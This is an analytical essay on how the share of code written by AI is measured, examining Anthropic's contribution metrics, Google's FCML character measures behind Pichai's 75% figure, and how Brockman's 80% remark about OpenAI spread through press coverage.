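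The count of pull requests has a much lower threshold, because a single matching line is enough. If Claude Code had produced all the AI text in the ten-change team and all four accepted suggestions had survived, the dashboard would show 80% for "PRs with Claude Code", although only 40% of the changes were agent-authored. The dashboard also counts accepted lines, which excludes rejected suggestions but includes code that people later delete. An engineer who accepts a 500-line draft, deletes it and accepts another of the same length has accepted 1,000 lines but can merge at most 500 of them.

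Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, which announced the dashboard, calls the matching code "assisted", as it does the share of Anthropic's own code. The term covers lines that Claude Code wrote and nobody changed, as well as lines that an engineer partly rewrote. Shortening "with Claude Code assistance" to "by Claude" therefore implies a stricter criterion for the same number.

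### Guessing from style and asking people

Without logs, signatures or sessions, researchers can try to recognise AI code from the text alone. Khosravani and Mockus list some clues that others have used: code from language models tends to be more predictable to a language model, more uniform in style and more repetitive. Git AI's makers reject this approach and call it an "anti-pattern", meaning a common practice that causes trouble. They sell an alternative, but their objection is reasonable where a company can record what its tools write.

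A classifier's errors don't cancel out. Suppose it correctly flags 90% of AI-written files and wrongly flags 10% of human-written ones. In a project of 1,000 files, 50 of them written by AI, it would flag 45 AI files and 95 human ones, and so report an AI share of 14% when the true share is 5%. If AI had written 750 of the files, the same classifier would report 70% instead of 75%. Because it overstates low shares and understates high ones, it would also make growth in AI's share look slower than it was.

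Mao and colleagues relied on comments in which programmers say they used AI, which is safer than judging the code's style. They sorted these comments with a set of rules and gave the unclear ones to a language model. In hand-checked samples, AI had been involved in 88 of 100 files that the rules accepted and in 5 of 100 that they rejected. The language model did slightly worse, with AI involved in 85 of 100 files it accepted and 7 of 100 it rejected. The researchers also had to work out how much code each comment referred to, since "by ChatGPT" might describe one function or the whole file. They were right about 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files. The method misses AI code that isn't labeled in a comment, which is presumably most of it.

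The remaining option is to ask people. A survey can cover every tool that an engineer uses, including a chatbot in a web browser, but engineers don't keep a tally of their lines. Khosravani and Mockus add that people may give the answer that makes them look good. Self-assessments can also be wrong. Robbes and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down by 19%. The experiment tested AI tools from early 2025 and measured speed, not authorship, but estimating what share of last month's code came from AI is hardly easier.

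### Hard cases

Suppose an engineer tells an agent to change the line "timeout = 30" to "timeout = 60", and it does. Editor logs, snapshots and session matching would all count the new line as written by AI, although the engineer decided every character of it. If the engineer had typed the 60 instead, the same line would count as written by the engineer.

The same problem arises on a smaller scale with code completion. Suppose an engineer types "calculateTot" and the tool adds "al". AI supplied 2 of the 14 characters, or 14%. If the company counts lines instead, the AI share is 100% if any accepted suggestion is enough to credit the line to AI, and 0% if AI must have written the whole line. Counting characters works best here, but it doesn't show whether the engineer already had the full word in mind, as most engineers would after typing that much of it.

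The results differ more when a person rewrites a third of an agent's draft. Suppose an engineer completely replaces 30 lines of a 90-line draft. The SWE-chat method credits the agent with the other 60 lines, or 67%. Anthropic doesn't specify whether its 20% rule compares single lines or the whole draft. If it compares single lines, the agent also gets credit for 60. If it compares the whole draft, the difference is 33% and the agent may get no credit. If the engineer instead corrects only a letter or two in each of the 30 lines, the agent's share is still 67% by the SWE-chat method but would be 100% under the 20% rule.

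Code that an engineer pastes from a chatbot is written by AI, just as an agent's code is, but most methods would miss it. Google's code completion measure excludes pasted characters. Methods that look for an agent's signature on the commit, or that match code to a coding session, would find neither. Mao and colleagues would find the code only if the engineer had left a comment about it. A survey, despite its faults, might be the only method that picks it up. This case was probably more important a few years ago, when chatbots were the usual source of long pieces of AI code. A company whose method misses pasted code but counts agents' code would see its AI share rise as engineers moved from chatbots to agents, even if AI wrote as much as before.

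Agents also copy code that people wrote. If an engineer typed 300 lines years ago and an agent moves them into a new file, snapshots and session matching would both count all 300 as written by AI. Searching for moved text first would reduce this error, but Anthropic, Git AI and Cursor don't mention doing this in their published rules.

### Who produced the text and who decided what it should do

These cases are hard to classify because the same person used to produce the code and decide what it should do, and now an engineer can do either without the other. A company could reasonably count either as writing the code.

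The main argument for crediting whoever produced the text is that a computer can record who that was. Two companies that agree on the rules can compare their results, and an auditor can check them. A company that knows which lines came from agents can also check those lines more closely for security weaknesses. Baumann and colleagues used a program to scan the commits in SWE-chat for such weaknesses. It found 0.47 new weaknesses per thousand lines where the agent had written at least 99% of the code, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. The two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, so the gap doesn't prove that agents write less secure code.

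The case for crediting whoever decided what the code should do is that typing is a small part of what makes programming difficult. The hard part is often working out what the program should do and noticing when it does something else, and people still do a lot of this when agents write all the text. Baumann and colleagues had a language model sort users into types. Even where agents wrote at least 99% of the code, the most common type (36.7% of sessions) was the "expert nitpicker", who has a fixed goal and keeps correcting the details. Users objected to or corrected the agent's work after roughly 46% of requests, and this rate hardly varied with how much of the code the agent wrote.

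But agents also make decisions. Some users in the same data gave vague instructions and left the choices to the agent, and Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. In the OpenAI example, the design was the engineer's, but the model chose what to measure and what to revise while the engineer slept. Nobody has a log that separates the agent's decisions from the person's. Crediting all the code to the person who set the task would be simple, but the AI share would then stay close to zero for as long as a person starts each task, however much the work changed.

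The origin of the text is therefore the better criterion for a published percentage, as long as nobody reads the result as a measure of who did the work. An engineer who dictates sixty exact edits and one who only asks for "a nicer sign-up page" can both have an AI share of 100%.

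## What Google's 75% can and cannot mean

Pichai did not define the 75%. But Google's engineers have published measures they use internally, and executives have described the company's earlier figures in several ways. This evidence rules out some readings of the 75% and makes one kind of measure more likely.

### How Google worded its figures

Pichai gave the figure twice on April 22, 2026. On stage it was "nearly 75%", and Capacity (2026), a trade news site, reported the same wording. Pichai also wrote a blog post about the event, which Google's *Featured authors* page lists as "Cloud Next '26: Momentum and innovation at Google scale". Keegan, in *🤖 75%*, reported a plain 75% from the post. The true value may therefore have been 73% or 74%, but this difference is tiny next to the effect of the definition. (The keynote contains a second "nearly 75%", from Thomas Kurian, the head of Google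 Cloud. That one is the share of cloud customers who use Google's AI products and has nothing to do with code.)

Most of the earlier figures come from executives' earnings calls with investment analysts. Fortune (2024) reported the first, from the October 2024 call. The transcript of Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025) includes Pichai's update from April 2025. For late 2025, Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026) gives a remark by Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, and Computer Weekly quotes another by Ashkenazi from the February 2026 call.

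| Date | Who | Figure and wording | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Pichai | "more than a quarter of all new code", "generated by AI, and then reviewed and accepted by engineers" | The Pragmatic Engineer |
| April 2025 | Pichai | "25% of code that's checked in involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions"; now "well over 30%" | Alphabet |
| Undated | Google's website | AI "helps generate 30% of new code" | Google |
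| Late 2025 | Ashkenazi | "nearly half" | Free Press Journal |
| February 2026 | Ashkenazi | "About 50% of our code is written by coding agents" | Computer Weekly |
| April 2026 | Pichai | "nearly 75% of all new code", "AI generated and approved by engineers" | *Google Cloud Next '26 Opening Keynote* |

Google's wording did not shift steadily from accepting suggestions to generating code as AI tools improved. Pichai said "generated by AI" in October 2024, then six months later described the same 25% as code that "involves people accepting" suggestions. Google's use of "AI generated" in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that it had adopted a stricter definition by then.

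The April 2025 remark is the most informative of these because it mentions both a stage (code that engineers have checked in, or added to the shared codebase) and a rule (someone accepted a suggestion). Pichai was answering an analyst's question and seemed to recall the earlier number from memory ("I think", "like, 25%"). The remark is also the most confusing, because it can be read in three ways. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) took it to mean that more than 30% of employees accepted AI-suggested code. Digital Watch's *Google boosts AI in coding and cloud growth* (2025) took it to mean that developers accepted AI suggestions in nearly one of every three code changes. A third reading is that AI suggestions supplied more than 30% of the text.

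Ashkenazi's remark in February 2026 is the only one that credits coding agents. If agents alone wrote half of the code, AI's total share was higher than half, since engineers also use code completion. But two months later Pichai gave 50% as AI's total for the fall and said Google was "now shifting to truly agentic workflows". He would be unlikely to describe the shift as happening now if agents had already been writing half the code for months. Ashkenazi probably used "coding agents" to mean AI coding tools in general.

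Ashkenazi said "nearly half" in late 2025 and "about 50%" in February, and Pichai said nearly 75% in April. Ashkenazi was probably repeating the earlier figure in February, since otherwise the share rose by about 25 points in under three months.

News outlets were still using the April figure half a year later, including EconoTimes on October 21, 2026. The next day, Fraga (2026) reported in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA* that Pichai thinks the percentage of code written by AI is no longer relevant at Google, which now tracks productivity and quality. If so, Google has less reason to update or explain the figure.

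### Accepted, typed and pasted characters

Google's published measures come from the teams that build its internal coding tools, and they cover code completion. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported in June 2024 that AI was completing 50% of code characters. They calculated this as follows:

AI share without pasted text = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + typed characters)

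A result of 50% means engineers accepted as many characters from the tool as they typed. The calculation excludes text they pasted.

Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, used a different main measure, the fraction of code written by ML, or FCML. (ML stands for machine learning, and an IDE is the program in which engineers edit code.) It puts most pasted text into the total:

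FCML = accepted AI characters ÷ (accepted AI characters + typed characters + pasted characters)

FCML includes pasted text in its total, except for pastes of 1,000 characters or more and pastes of whole files. Over four weeks in March 2025, FCML was 28.7%. With all pasted text excluded from the total, it would have been 70.6%.

These two percentages are enough to work out the whole mix. Take 100 characters that entered files through the editor in one of the three ways. FCML says that 28.7 of them were accepted from AI. Those 28.7 characters are also 70.6% of the accepted and typed characters together, so:

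- Accepted and typed together: 28.7 ÷ 0.706 = 40.7
- Typed: 40.7 − 28.7 = 12.0
- Pasted: 100 − 40.7 = 59.3

Out of every 100 characters, about 29 came from AI suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. The average accepted suggestion added 62 characters, and for each one, engineers typed about 26 and pasted about 128.

Typing was already a minor source of text at Google in March 2025, and pasting was by far the largest. Since FCML excludes the biggest pastes, pasting's actual share must have been even larger. If the excluded pastes had added 50 characters for every 100 that FCML counts, AI's share would have been 19%.

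Leaving out pasted text makes sense if the reader wants to know who composed text that didn't exist before, because an engineer who copies a function from another file has composed nothing. But pasted text belongs in the total if the reader wants to know where the new text in the files came from. Either way, FCML doesn't count pasted text as AI's, even if AI originally wrote it. If half the pasted characters had originally come from AI, counting them as AI's would have raised its share from 28.7% to 58%.

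Both versions also count characters when they enter a file, so they include accepted and typed text that the engineer later deletes.

These properties matter less for FCML's original purpose, which was to help improve the tool. Tabachnyk and colleagues wanted to raise FCML while keeping the acceptance rate steady, since a falling acceptance rate would be a sign that the tool was annoying people with poor suggestions. The acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by all accepted and rejected ones, and a rejected suggestion counts only if it was visible for at least 750 milliseconds. The rate was 37% in June 2024 and 45% in March 2025, figures that are easy to mistake for the share of code written by AI.

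FCML can rise without any improvement in the AI model. Google's tool used to be too slow for fast typists, because each keystroke changed the text the model had to continue. The team began storing and reusing recent suggestions. If the model had suggested "Build" and the engineer then typed "Bu", the tool could offer "ild" at once instead of running the model again. This raised FCML by 41% relative to its earlier level. Giving the model more relevant code from the engineer's open files raised it by another 11% in a two-week experiment with more than 2,500 users in each group.

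### From FCML to the public figures

Neither Pichai nor Tabachnyk and colleagues connect FCML to the figures from the earnings calls. The case for a connection is indirect and has five premises:

1. Pichai's figures for October 2024 and April 2025 came from a single measure.
2. Google's code completion measure without pasted text stood at 50% in June 2024 and 70.6% in March 2025.
3. A measure at those levels cannot have produced "more than a quarter" in October 2024 and "well over 30%" in April 2025.
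4. The measure with pasted text was 28.7% in March 2025, close to what Pichai said a month later.
5. Pichai's figures came from a measure that Google's tools teams already kept, or from one much like it.

If all five hold, the public figures up to spring 2025 probably measured characters, with pasted text in the total.

The evidence for the first premise is that Pichai, after recalling the 25%, said "that number" had since passed 30%. This shows that he thought of the two figures as one series, though it doesn't rule out that Google adjusted the method in between.

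The second and third premises are the firmest part of the argument. Maxim Tabachnyk co-wrote both publications, and their formulas are the same when pasted text is left out. To match the public series, this measure would have had to fall from 50% in June 2024 to little more than 25% in October, then reach 70.6% by March, while Pichai reported only a modest rise. So Pichai wasn't reporting the AI share of accepted and typed characters. Someone who read the June post and then heard the October call could easily have concluded that AI's share at Google had halved over the summer.

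The match in the fourth premise is close but not exact, since Pichai said "well over" 30% and 28.7% is below that. One month of growth could explain part of the gap, and other AI tools in the editor could explain the rest. With Google's Transform Code tool, an engineer selects some code and describes an edit in words. Its users made an average of 11 requests a week and accepted 68% of the suggestions. Another tool adapts pasted code to its surroundings, and by June 2024 it accounted for about 2% of code in the editor (again excluding pasted text from the total). FCML for code completion leaves out both tools. To raise the share from 28.7% to, say, 33%, they would have needed to add about 6 characters for every 100 that FCML counted, which seems plausible.

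A rough estimate is also consistent with the October figure. In June 2024, engineers accepted as many AI-suggested characters as they typed. If pasted text made up 59% of all characters then, as it did in March 2025, the other 41% would have split evenly, and the AI share of all characters would have been about 20%. A straight line from 20% in June to 28.7% in March passes through roughly 25% in late October, when Pichai said "more than a quarter". The size of the rise is also plausible, since the two improvements to code completion would have taken FCML from about 18% to 28.7% if their effects multiply.

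This check assumes that the amount of pasting stayed constant, and nobody outside Google knows whether it did. Still, the measure that includes pasted text comes close to both public figures without special adjustment, while the measure that excludes it is far from both.

The same data count against the two press readings of Pichai's April 2025 remark. Tabachnyk and colleagues studied about 54,000 developers, of whom 36,000 started using Transform Code during 2024. If two thirds of them started using one optional tool, the share who accepted AI code from any tool must have been far above 30%. CRN's reading could still work if the total included all Google employees, many of whom write no code, but Pichai was talking about a percentage of code.

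The third reading, by amount of text, fits best. The wording "25% of code that's checked in involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" does sound like a count of changes with some AI text in them, but engineers accepted suggestions too often for the reading by changes to be likely. At 62 characters per accepted suggestion and an FCML of 28.7%, they accepted one for every 216 characters of new text. A change that adds 700 characters (20 lines of 35) would therefore contain about three accepted suggestions on average. Far more than a third of changes would have contained some AI text, unless engineers accepted most of their suggestions in a small minority of changes, or most changes were tiny or came from automatic systems.

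### Three objections

The match could be a coincidence. Google has published many percentages about AI and code, including those from its migration studies, so it isn't surprising that one of them is near 30%. The October check makes coincidence only slightly less likely, because it relies on the assumption about pasting, which was made for convenience and without evidence.

The two measures also count code at different stages. FCML counts text when an engineer accepts it in the editor, while Pichai spoke of code that engineers had checked in. Pichai may have been speaking loosely, or Google could have a second measure that follows accepted text until the change is merged. Chandra and Tabachnyk write that the company's logs cover code edits, copying and pasting, code review and the submission of changes, so it has the data to build one. Such a measure might give results close to FCML's if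 engineers deleted AI text and other text at similar rates before merging. The argument therefore supports a measure like FCML, but not necessarily FCML itself.

The third objection, which is correct, is that FCML covers only code completion, so even if it explains the figures of 2024 and early 2025, it can't explain the later ones.

### Why the later figures need a wider measure

In the example of 100 characters from March 2025, FCML would have risen from 28.7% to 41% if code completion had replaced every typed character while engineers pasted as much as before. That is still below the 50% for fall 2025. If engineers had instead stopped pasting and nothing else had changed, FCML would have been 70.6%, still below 75%. Code completion could have reached 75% only if engineers had pasted almost nothing and also typed less than before.

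It is much more likely that Google began to count other tools. FCML, as Tabachnyk and colleagues define it, excludes the work of coding agents because agents do not accept suggestions in an editor. They divide AI's progress in software engineering into three stages. In the first, AI helps an engineer do some tasks faster. Under supervision, it carries out whole tasks in the second stage and the entire process from planning to release in the third. Code completion and Transform Code both belong to the first stage. Tabachnyk and colleagues mention agents mainly when discussing the future, where they write that companies had not yet used such products long enough to learn as much about them.

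By April 2026 Google was using agents for substantial work. Pichai's example in the keynote was a complex code migration that engineers carried out with planning, coordinating and coding agents.

Suppose Google added agents' text to FCML and nothing changed within the editor. For every 100 characters that enter files through the editor, of which 28.7 come from AI, let agents write another X characters. Then:

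AI share = (28.7 + X) ÷ (100 + X)

The share reaches 50% when X is about 43 and 75% when X is about 185. Between fall 2025 and April 2026, agents' output would thus have had to grow more than fourfold compared with the text from the editor. That is fast, but it is the sort of growth one would expect while a company moves its engineers to agents. At 75%, the new text would consist of:

| Source of the text | Share of new characters |
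|---|---|
| Agents | 65% |
| Code completion | 10% |
| Typing | 4% |
| Pasting | 21% |

These are illustrations, not estimates of what happened at Google. The mix within the editor has surely changed since March 2025, if only because engineers no longer paste code for tasks they hand to an agent. But the calculation shows that Google could have produced the whole public series with one kind of measure, as long as it widened that measure at some point.

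If Google began counting agents and other tools between April and fall 2025, part of the rise from "well over 30%" to 50% came from the new counting method, not from a change in how engineers worked. The rise from 50% to 75% is more reliable, because Pichai gave both numbers in one sentence and presumably meant them to be comparable.

Taken literally, Ashkenazi's remark means that agents alone wrote 50% of new characters. The formula would then give an X of 100 and, with code completion included, a total AI share of 64%. If the 75% in April also covered only agents, the total would be 82%. These totals conflict with Pichai's statement that 50% of new code was "AI generated" in the fall, which is another reason to doubt the literal reading.

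### Definitions still open for the 75%

| What Google may be counting | What 75% would then mean | Fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Characters from all AI tools, with pasted text in the total | People typed or pasted a quarter of new characters | Good, since it continues the measure that fits early 2025 |
| Characters from all AI tools, without pasted text | AI wrote three characters for every one that people typed | Poor, since code completion alone had reached 70.6% by March 2025 |
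| Lines added in merged changes | AI produced three of every four new lines | Possible, and a natural reading of "new code" |
| Changes with some AI text | A quarter of changes had no AI text at all | Poor for early 2025, so it would require a new measure |
| Changes that agents produced | Agents wrote three of every four changes | Doubtful, since Pichai said the shift to agents was still under way |

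The evidence comes closest to excluding the second row. Code completion stood at 70.6% by that measure in March 2025, so a total of 50% for all AI tools that fall would mean AI's share had dropped by 20 points while engineers were getting more and better tools. The 75% is therefore very unlikely to be the same measure a year later, even though it is close to 70.6%.

Google's 75% could also be a share of lines rather than characters. Agents produce whole lines, and a company combining figures from a dozen tools may find lines easier to count than keystrokes. Google would then have to decide who gets credit for a line that AI wrote and an engineer corrected. Its migration studies treat such corrections in more than one way, so they don't settle the question.

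The weakest claim in the table is the share of changes that contain some AI text, since a change would count if an engineer accepted a single suggestion. Google could be using such a measure in 2026, even though it fits the 2025 data badly. But then the 50% in Pichai's "up from 50%" would have to be the same measure, taken in the fall. If engineers were still accepting suggestions at the March rate, far more than half of all changes would probably have contained some AI text by then.

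Google's 75% probably covers a mixture of completions, requested edits and agents' work, rather than only changes that agents produced. In the keynote, Pichai presents agents as what comes after the 75%. He says "We've been using AI to generate code internally at Google for a while", then gives the percentage, then turns to the shift to agents. If the figure counted only agents' changes, as many readers will assume, it would be a much stronger claim than any of the others, because it would mean that engineers had handed over most of their coding tasks completely.

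Whichever row is right, it is also unclear whether Google counts code from other companies' tools. According to The Decoder, Google's engineers use the company's own Gemini models, but some employees at its AI laboratory DeepMind may use Anthropic's Claude Code. If Google takes its numbers from the logs of its own tools, it would either leave this code out or count it as human. The effect on a figure for all of Google is probably small, because only some DeepMind employees are involved, but the same rule could matter a lot at a company that buys most of its AI tools from others.

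It is also unclear how Google treats large automated projects. A large migration under way in April 2026 could have raised that month's figure. Pichai's "today" and "last fall" are both imprecise. If "today" meant a single week or month, the 75% might reflect such a temporary increase. If it meant a quarter, a temporary increase would matter less, but the figure would lag if the share was rising quickly.

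FCML also ignores large pastes. This is reasonable for a completion tool, which could never have suggested a whole file, but it makes less sense once agents are counted, because agents write whole files. If Google kept the exclusion after adding agents, a new file of 5,000 characters would count in full when an agent wrote it and not at all when an engineer pasted it in, which would push the AI share up. If engineers pasted in 50 such characters for every 285 that the wider measure counts, as in the calculation above, including them would lower the AI share from 75% to 64%.

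### What "approved by engineers" adds

The phrase seems to mean that the 75% leaves out suggestions engineers rejected and drafts they threw away, which a count of everything the tools produced would include. It also means that agents were not adding this code to Google's codebase without a person's consent. In 2024 this was hardly worth stating, because a completion tool can't submit code by itself, but an agent could be set up to do so.

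But approval does not distinguish AI-written code from the rest if engineers approve all code at Google, as Keegan's summary has it. (Pichai's own sentence is only about the AI-generated part.)

It is also unclear whose approval Pichai meant. The engineer writing the code accepts a suggestion by pressing a key, often after reading only a few words, while a colleague reviews the finished change. The October 2024 wording, "reviewed and accepted by engineers", could describe either step or both. Chandra and Tabachnyk observe that, with AI suggestions, "the code author increasingly becomes a reviewer", which makes the two steps even harder to tell apart. An engineer who checks an agent's work before submitting it has reviewed it in the everyday sense, but has not given the independent second opinion that code review normally provides.

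Approval also does not show who wrote the final text of a change. By June 2024, Google's engineers were using AI assistance to address more than 8% of the comments they received in code review, so a change that a person typed can contain AI text by the time a colleague approves it.

When engineers edit AI's drafts, the percentage depends on whether Google credits AI with its first draft or only with the text that remains after editing. If AI drafted 75% of the new code and engineers then rewrote a fifth of those drafts by hand, keeping the length the same, AI's share of the approved text would be 60%. "AI generated and approved by engineers" would fairly describe the process whether Google reported 75% or 60%.

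## Where OpenAI's 80% comes from

Pichai's 75% clearly describes Google's own code. OpenAI's 80% has a more basic problem, because Brockman may not have been talking about OpenAI's code.

### What Brockman told the founders

At Sequoia's event, the interviewer asked how startup founders should build companies when each new AI model might make their products obsolete. Brockman advised them to "lean in" and gave the events of December as a reason. In the transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, he says, "I think that we went from these agentic coding tools being like" 20% of "your code" to 80%. He added that the tools had gone from a "sideshow" to "the main thing that you're doing".

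The word "we" is the best evidence that he meant OpenAI. But he switched to "your" in the same sentence, and in the next he said "we're doing that across all of the work that people do with computers". That "we" might mean the AI industry, or OpenAI as a maker of tools, but the work he describes can't be only that of OpenAI's staff.

The interviewer then turned to OpenAI's own practice, asking how the company used Codex differently from everybody else. Brockman's comment that a human is responsible for all merged code is about OpenAI, but it contains no percentage.

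A few minutes earlier, Brockman had also estimated that AI was "about 80% of the way" to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), although nobody can measure that progress.

### How the remark became a company statistic

Reports of the talk described the code in different ways. Besides those in The Next Web and Shopifreaks, they include Benzinga's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%*, TelecomLive's *OpenAI president says AI now writes up to 80% of code* and a June newsletter article, *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026).

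| Source | The code in question |
|---|---|
| Brockman's talk | "your code" |
| Shopifreaks | "code" |
| Benzinga | "developer code" |
| The Next Web | "the company's code" |
| TelecomLive | "the code base" |
| *RSI Is the New AGI* | "that company's code", with AI "authoring or co-authoring" it |

"Developer code" is a fair paraphrase of "your code". But Benzinga then cited Google's 75% under a heading about big technology companies "already living this reality", so readers could easily assume the two numbers are the same kind of statistic.

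The Next Web credited the company version to Business Insider. Its article doesn't quote Brockman giving a percentage for OpenAI in the talk. It also dates the talk to Thursday, April 30, when the video came out, instead of April 20, so its writer was probably relying on other coverage. Both of its interpretations of the 80% assume that the number describes OpenAI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, then repeated the headline. He was making a point about the quality of AI code in *A model that produces code which compiles and passes the tests*, and his readers may have been even less inclined to doubt the number's origin because he is a sceptic.

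TelecomLive's version is the least plausible. In it, AI had written roughly 20% of the codebase around December and a much larger share since. Brockman was talking about new code. For AI's share of a codebase to rise from 20% to 80% with nothing deleted, AI would have to add three times as much code as the codebase already contained, while people added none.

The phrase "authoring or co-authoring" does not come from the passage in the talk either. *RSI Is the New AGI* is mainly about Anthropic, and it describes Anthropic's 80% as "authorship or co-authorship" just before it mentions OpenAI. The writer probably reused that wording for OpenAI. It loosens the criterion from code that AI wrote to code that AI helped write.

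### Brockman's other remarks that month

Early in April, Brockman had used the same two numbers for the share of tasks that models could do. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked him what had happened in December 2025. Brockman replied that new models had gone from "being able to do like 20% of your tasks to like 80%", and that people now had to rebuild their way of working around AI. His example was a prompt he had used for years to test models, which asks for a website that had once taken him months to build. During 2025 this took about four hours and several prompts, and in December it took one prompt.

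This is evidence of what the models can do, which is different from how much code they write. Suppose AI can do eight of a programmer's ten tasks. Those eight need 50 lines of code each, and the other two need 300 each. If the programmer hands all eight to AI, it writes 400 of the 1,000 lines, or 40%. If the programmer hands over only four, AI writes 20%.

Later in April, Brockman answered a question about OpenAI's own code on the podcast The Knowledge Project. Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman* quotes him as saying "it's hard to know what percent is not". That answer is hard to reconcile with a measured 80%. If OpenAI had such a measurement and Brockman trusted it, he would have known that 20% was not written by AI. He may have had no reliable count, or he may have meant that people wrote so little of the code that it was hard to find, which would put the AI share well above 80%. The Next Web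 took the answer as a sign of a broader measure, in which AI had some part in 80% of the work. But if work without AI was hard to find, that measure should also have been close to 100%.

### What OpenAI has published about its own coding

OpenAI has published many figures about its staff's use of Codex, but most count people or AI output rather than code in the codebase.

At OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said that "almost all new code written at OpenAI today is written by Codex users", according to TechYes' *Sam Altman*. This describes who writes the code, not how much of it Codex writes. An engineer who asked Codex one question a week and typed everything else would still be a Codex user, and all of that engineer's code would count. Altman's statement could therefore be true whether AI wrote 5% or 95% of the code.

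OpenAI has also published figures on how many of its engineers use Codex. In December 2025 it said that nearly all of them did. By April 2026 the company was reporting that 95% of its engineers used Codex every week and that this had raised the number of pull requests by 70%, according to LatestLY (2026). AI's share can't be calculated from that increase alone. Suppose engineers used to submit 100 changes a month, all their own work, and now submit 170. AI could have made only the additional 70, which would be 41% of the total. It could also have made 80% of the total, if people's own changes fell from 100 to 34.

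The most detailed data come from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, June 2026), a paper by OpenAI's economists and outside researchers. The data are counts of output tokens, the small pieces of text that an AI model produces. As of June 11, Codex accounted for 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's workers generated with Codex and ChatGPT together.

The 99.8% figure shows which of two OpenAI products the staff use. It doesn't measure AI's share of code, because the total contains only text from AI. The figure could still have been 99.8% if OpenAI's engineers had typed every line of the company's code and used Codex only to explain it to them. Much of the text isn't code, since staff also use Codex for research, planning, documents and messages.

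The paper's figures also depend heavily on whether one averages across people or measures their combined output. Among engineers at other organizations, Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens but 88.3% of all the engineers' tokens combined. The figures differ because the people who use Codex generate far more text. Suppose three engineers each get 1,000 tokens from ChatGPT and a fourth gets 27,000 from Codex. The average Codex share is 25%, but Codex has produced 90% of the total. Shares of code can differ in the same way, so a company could truthfully report that AI writes 80% of its code even if its typical engineer still types most of theirs.

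The Next Web's article on the paper, *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* (2026), put use of Codex at nearly 98% of all employees, up from about 40% in August 2025. It fairly objected that every number came from the company that sells the product. Johnston and colleagues mention training sessions, a company-wide effort to adopt Codex and unlimited use, and they warn that OpenAI is "not representative of the typical organization today" partly for these reasons. The article is therefore mistaken in its other objection, that the paper does not address whether OpenAI encourages its staff to use Codex.

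Some OpenAI statements put AI's share of code at or near 100%, but only for a single person or project. In January 2026, an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon gave this estimate for their own work: "100%, I don't write code anymore" (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*).

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project that three engineers built by directing Codex, with no existing human-written code to start from. After five months it had about a million lines, including documentation and internal tools, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. A project like this could noticeably raise a company's AI share. If OpenAI's other teams had merged 4 million lines in the same period and AI had written half of them, adding a million lines from Codex would have raised the total share from 50% to 60%. (The 4 million and the half are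 invented.)

OpenAI doesn't always credit AI for the code, either. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day and contribute code faster than before, under the heading "Researchers are writing more code and running more experiments". Agents presumably produced much of that code, which would count as AI-written if classified by what generated the text.

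### Four readings of the 80%

If Brockman meant a measured share of OpenAI's lines, the share quadrupled in a month. With total output unchanged, AI would have had to write four times as much code in late December as in late November, and people a quarter as much. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median engineer's output tokens rose 27-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, or about 60% a month if growth was steady. A fourfold rise in one month would have been exceptional, but this comparison doesn't rule it out, because growth may have been faster in December and tokens are a poor substitute for lines. The systems engineer in Brockman's story had got no value from any model up to GPT-5.3, which came out after December, so the change had not yet reached everyone at OpenAI.

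Brockman could instead have meant the share of work in which AI had some part. That would make the 80% plausible, but the 20% would be implausibly low for OpenAI. Codex users were already writing almost all of the company's new code in October, so AI probably had some part in more than 20% of the work by November. He also said that the tools were "writing" the code, which is an odd way to describe answering questions or suggesting a correction.

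The evidence better supports reading the 80% as the share of tasks that AI can do. Only weeks earlier, he had given the same numbers for the same month when describing such tasks, and had drawn much the same lesson from them. But he told the founders how much code AI tools were writing, not what share of tasks they could do. He may have been careless about the difference.

The last possibility is that the numbers were a rough illustration of how a programmer's work had changed. This fits the wording "your code", the round numbers, the hedges ("I think", "like") and the answer's purpose of persuading founders to use the tools. But the numbers would be wrong for the average programmer. In June 2026, Codex produced only 26.8% of the average outside engineer's tokens, and at the start of the year it had produced about a fifth of that share. Many of these engineers did not use Codex at all, although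 some may have used another company's agent. Brockman was more likely describing people who had adopted the new tools, probably with his colleagues in mind.

The evidence favours this last reading, and the remark about tasks was probably the same idea in different words. The case against a measured share of the company's code is strong but not conclusive, because "we" could mean OpenAI, and its president would be in a position to know the number. An internal count of about 20% in November and 80% at the end of December would overturn that case.

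### The company-wide figure from May

OpenAI's actual share may still have been close to 80%. In mid-May 2026 another executive did give a figure for the whole company. Pragya Misra, OpenAI's head of strategy and global affairs, told an audience in India that "almost 80% of code at OpenAI is written using Codex", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI's Pragya Misra revealed that Codex writes nearly 80% of company’s code* (2026). Misra was explaining why OpenAI could release products so quickly.

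Misra may have been quoting an internal measurement. But headlines had been attributing the same number to Brockman for two weeks, so the two statements may not be independent. If both figures are measurements, AI's share of OpenAI's code hardly changed between the end of December (80%) and mid-May ("almost 80%"), although it probably should have risen, since the use of Codex grew rapidly in those months.

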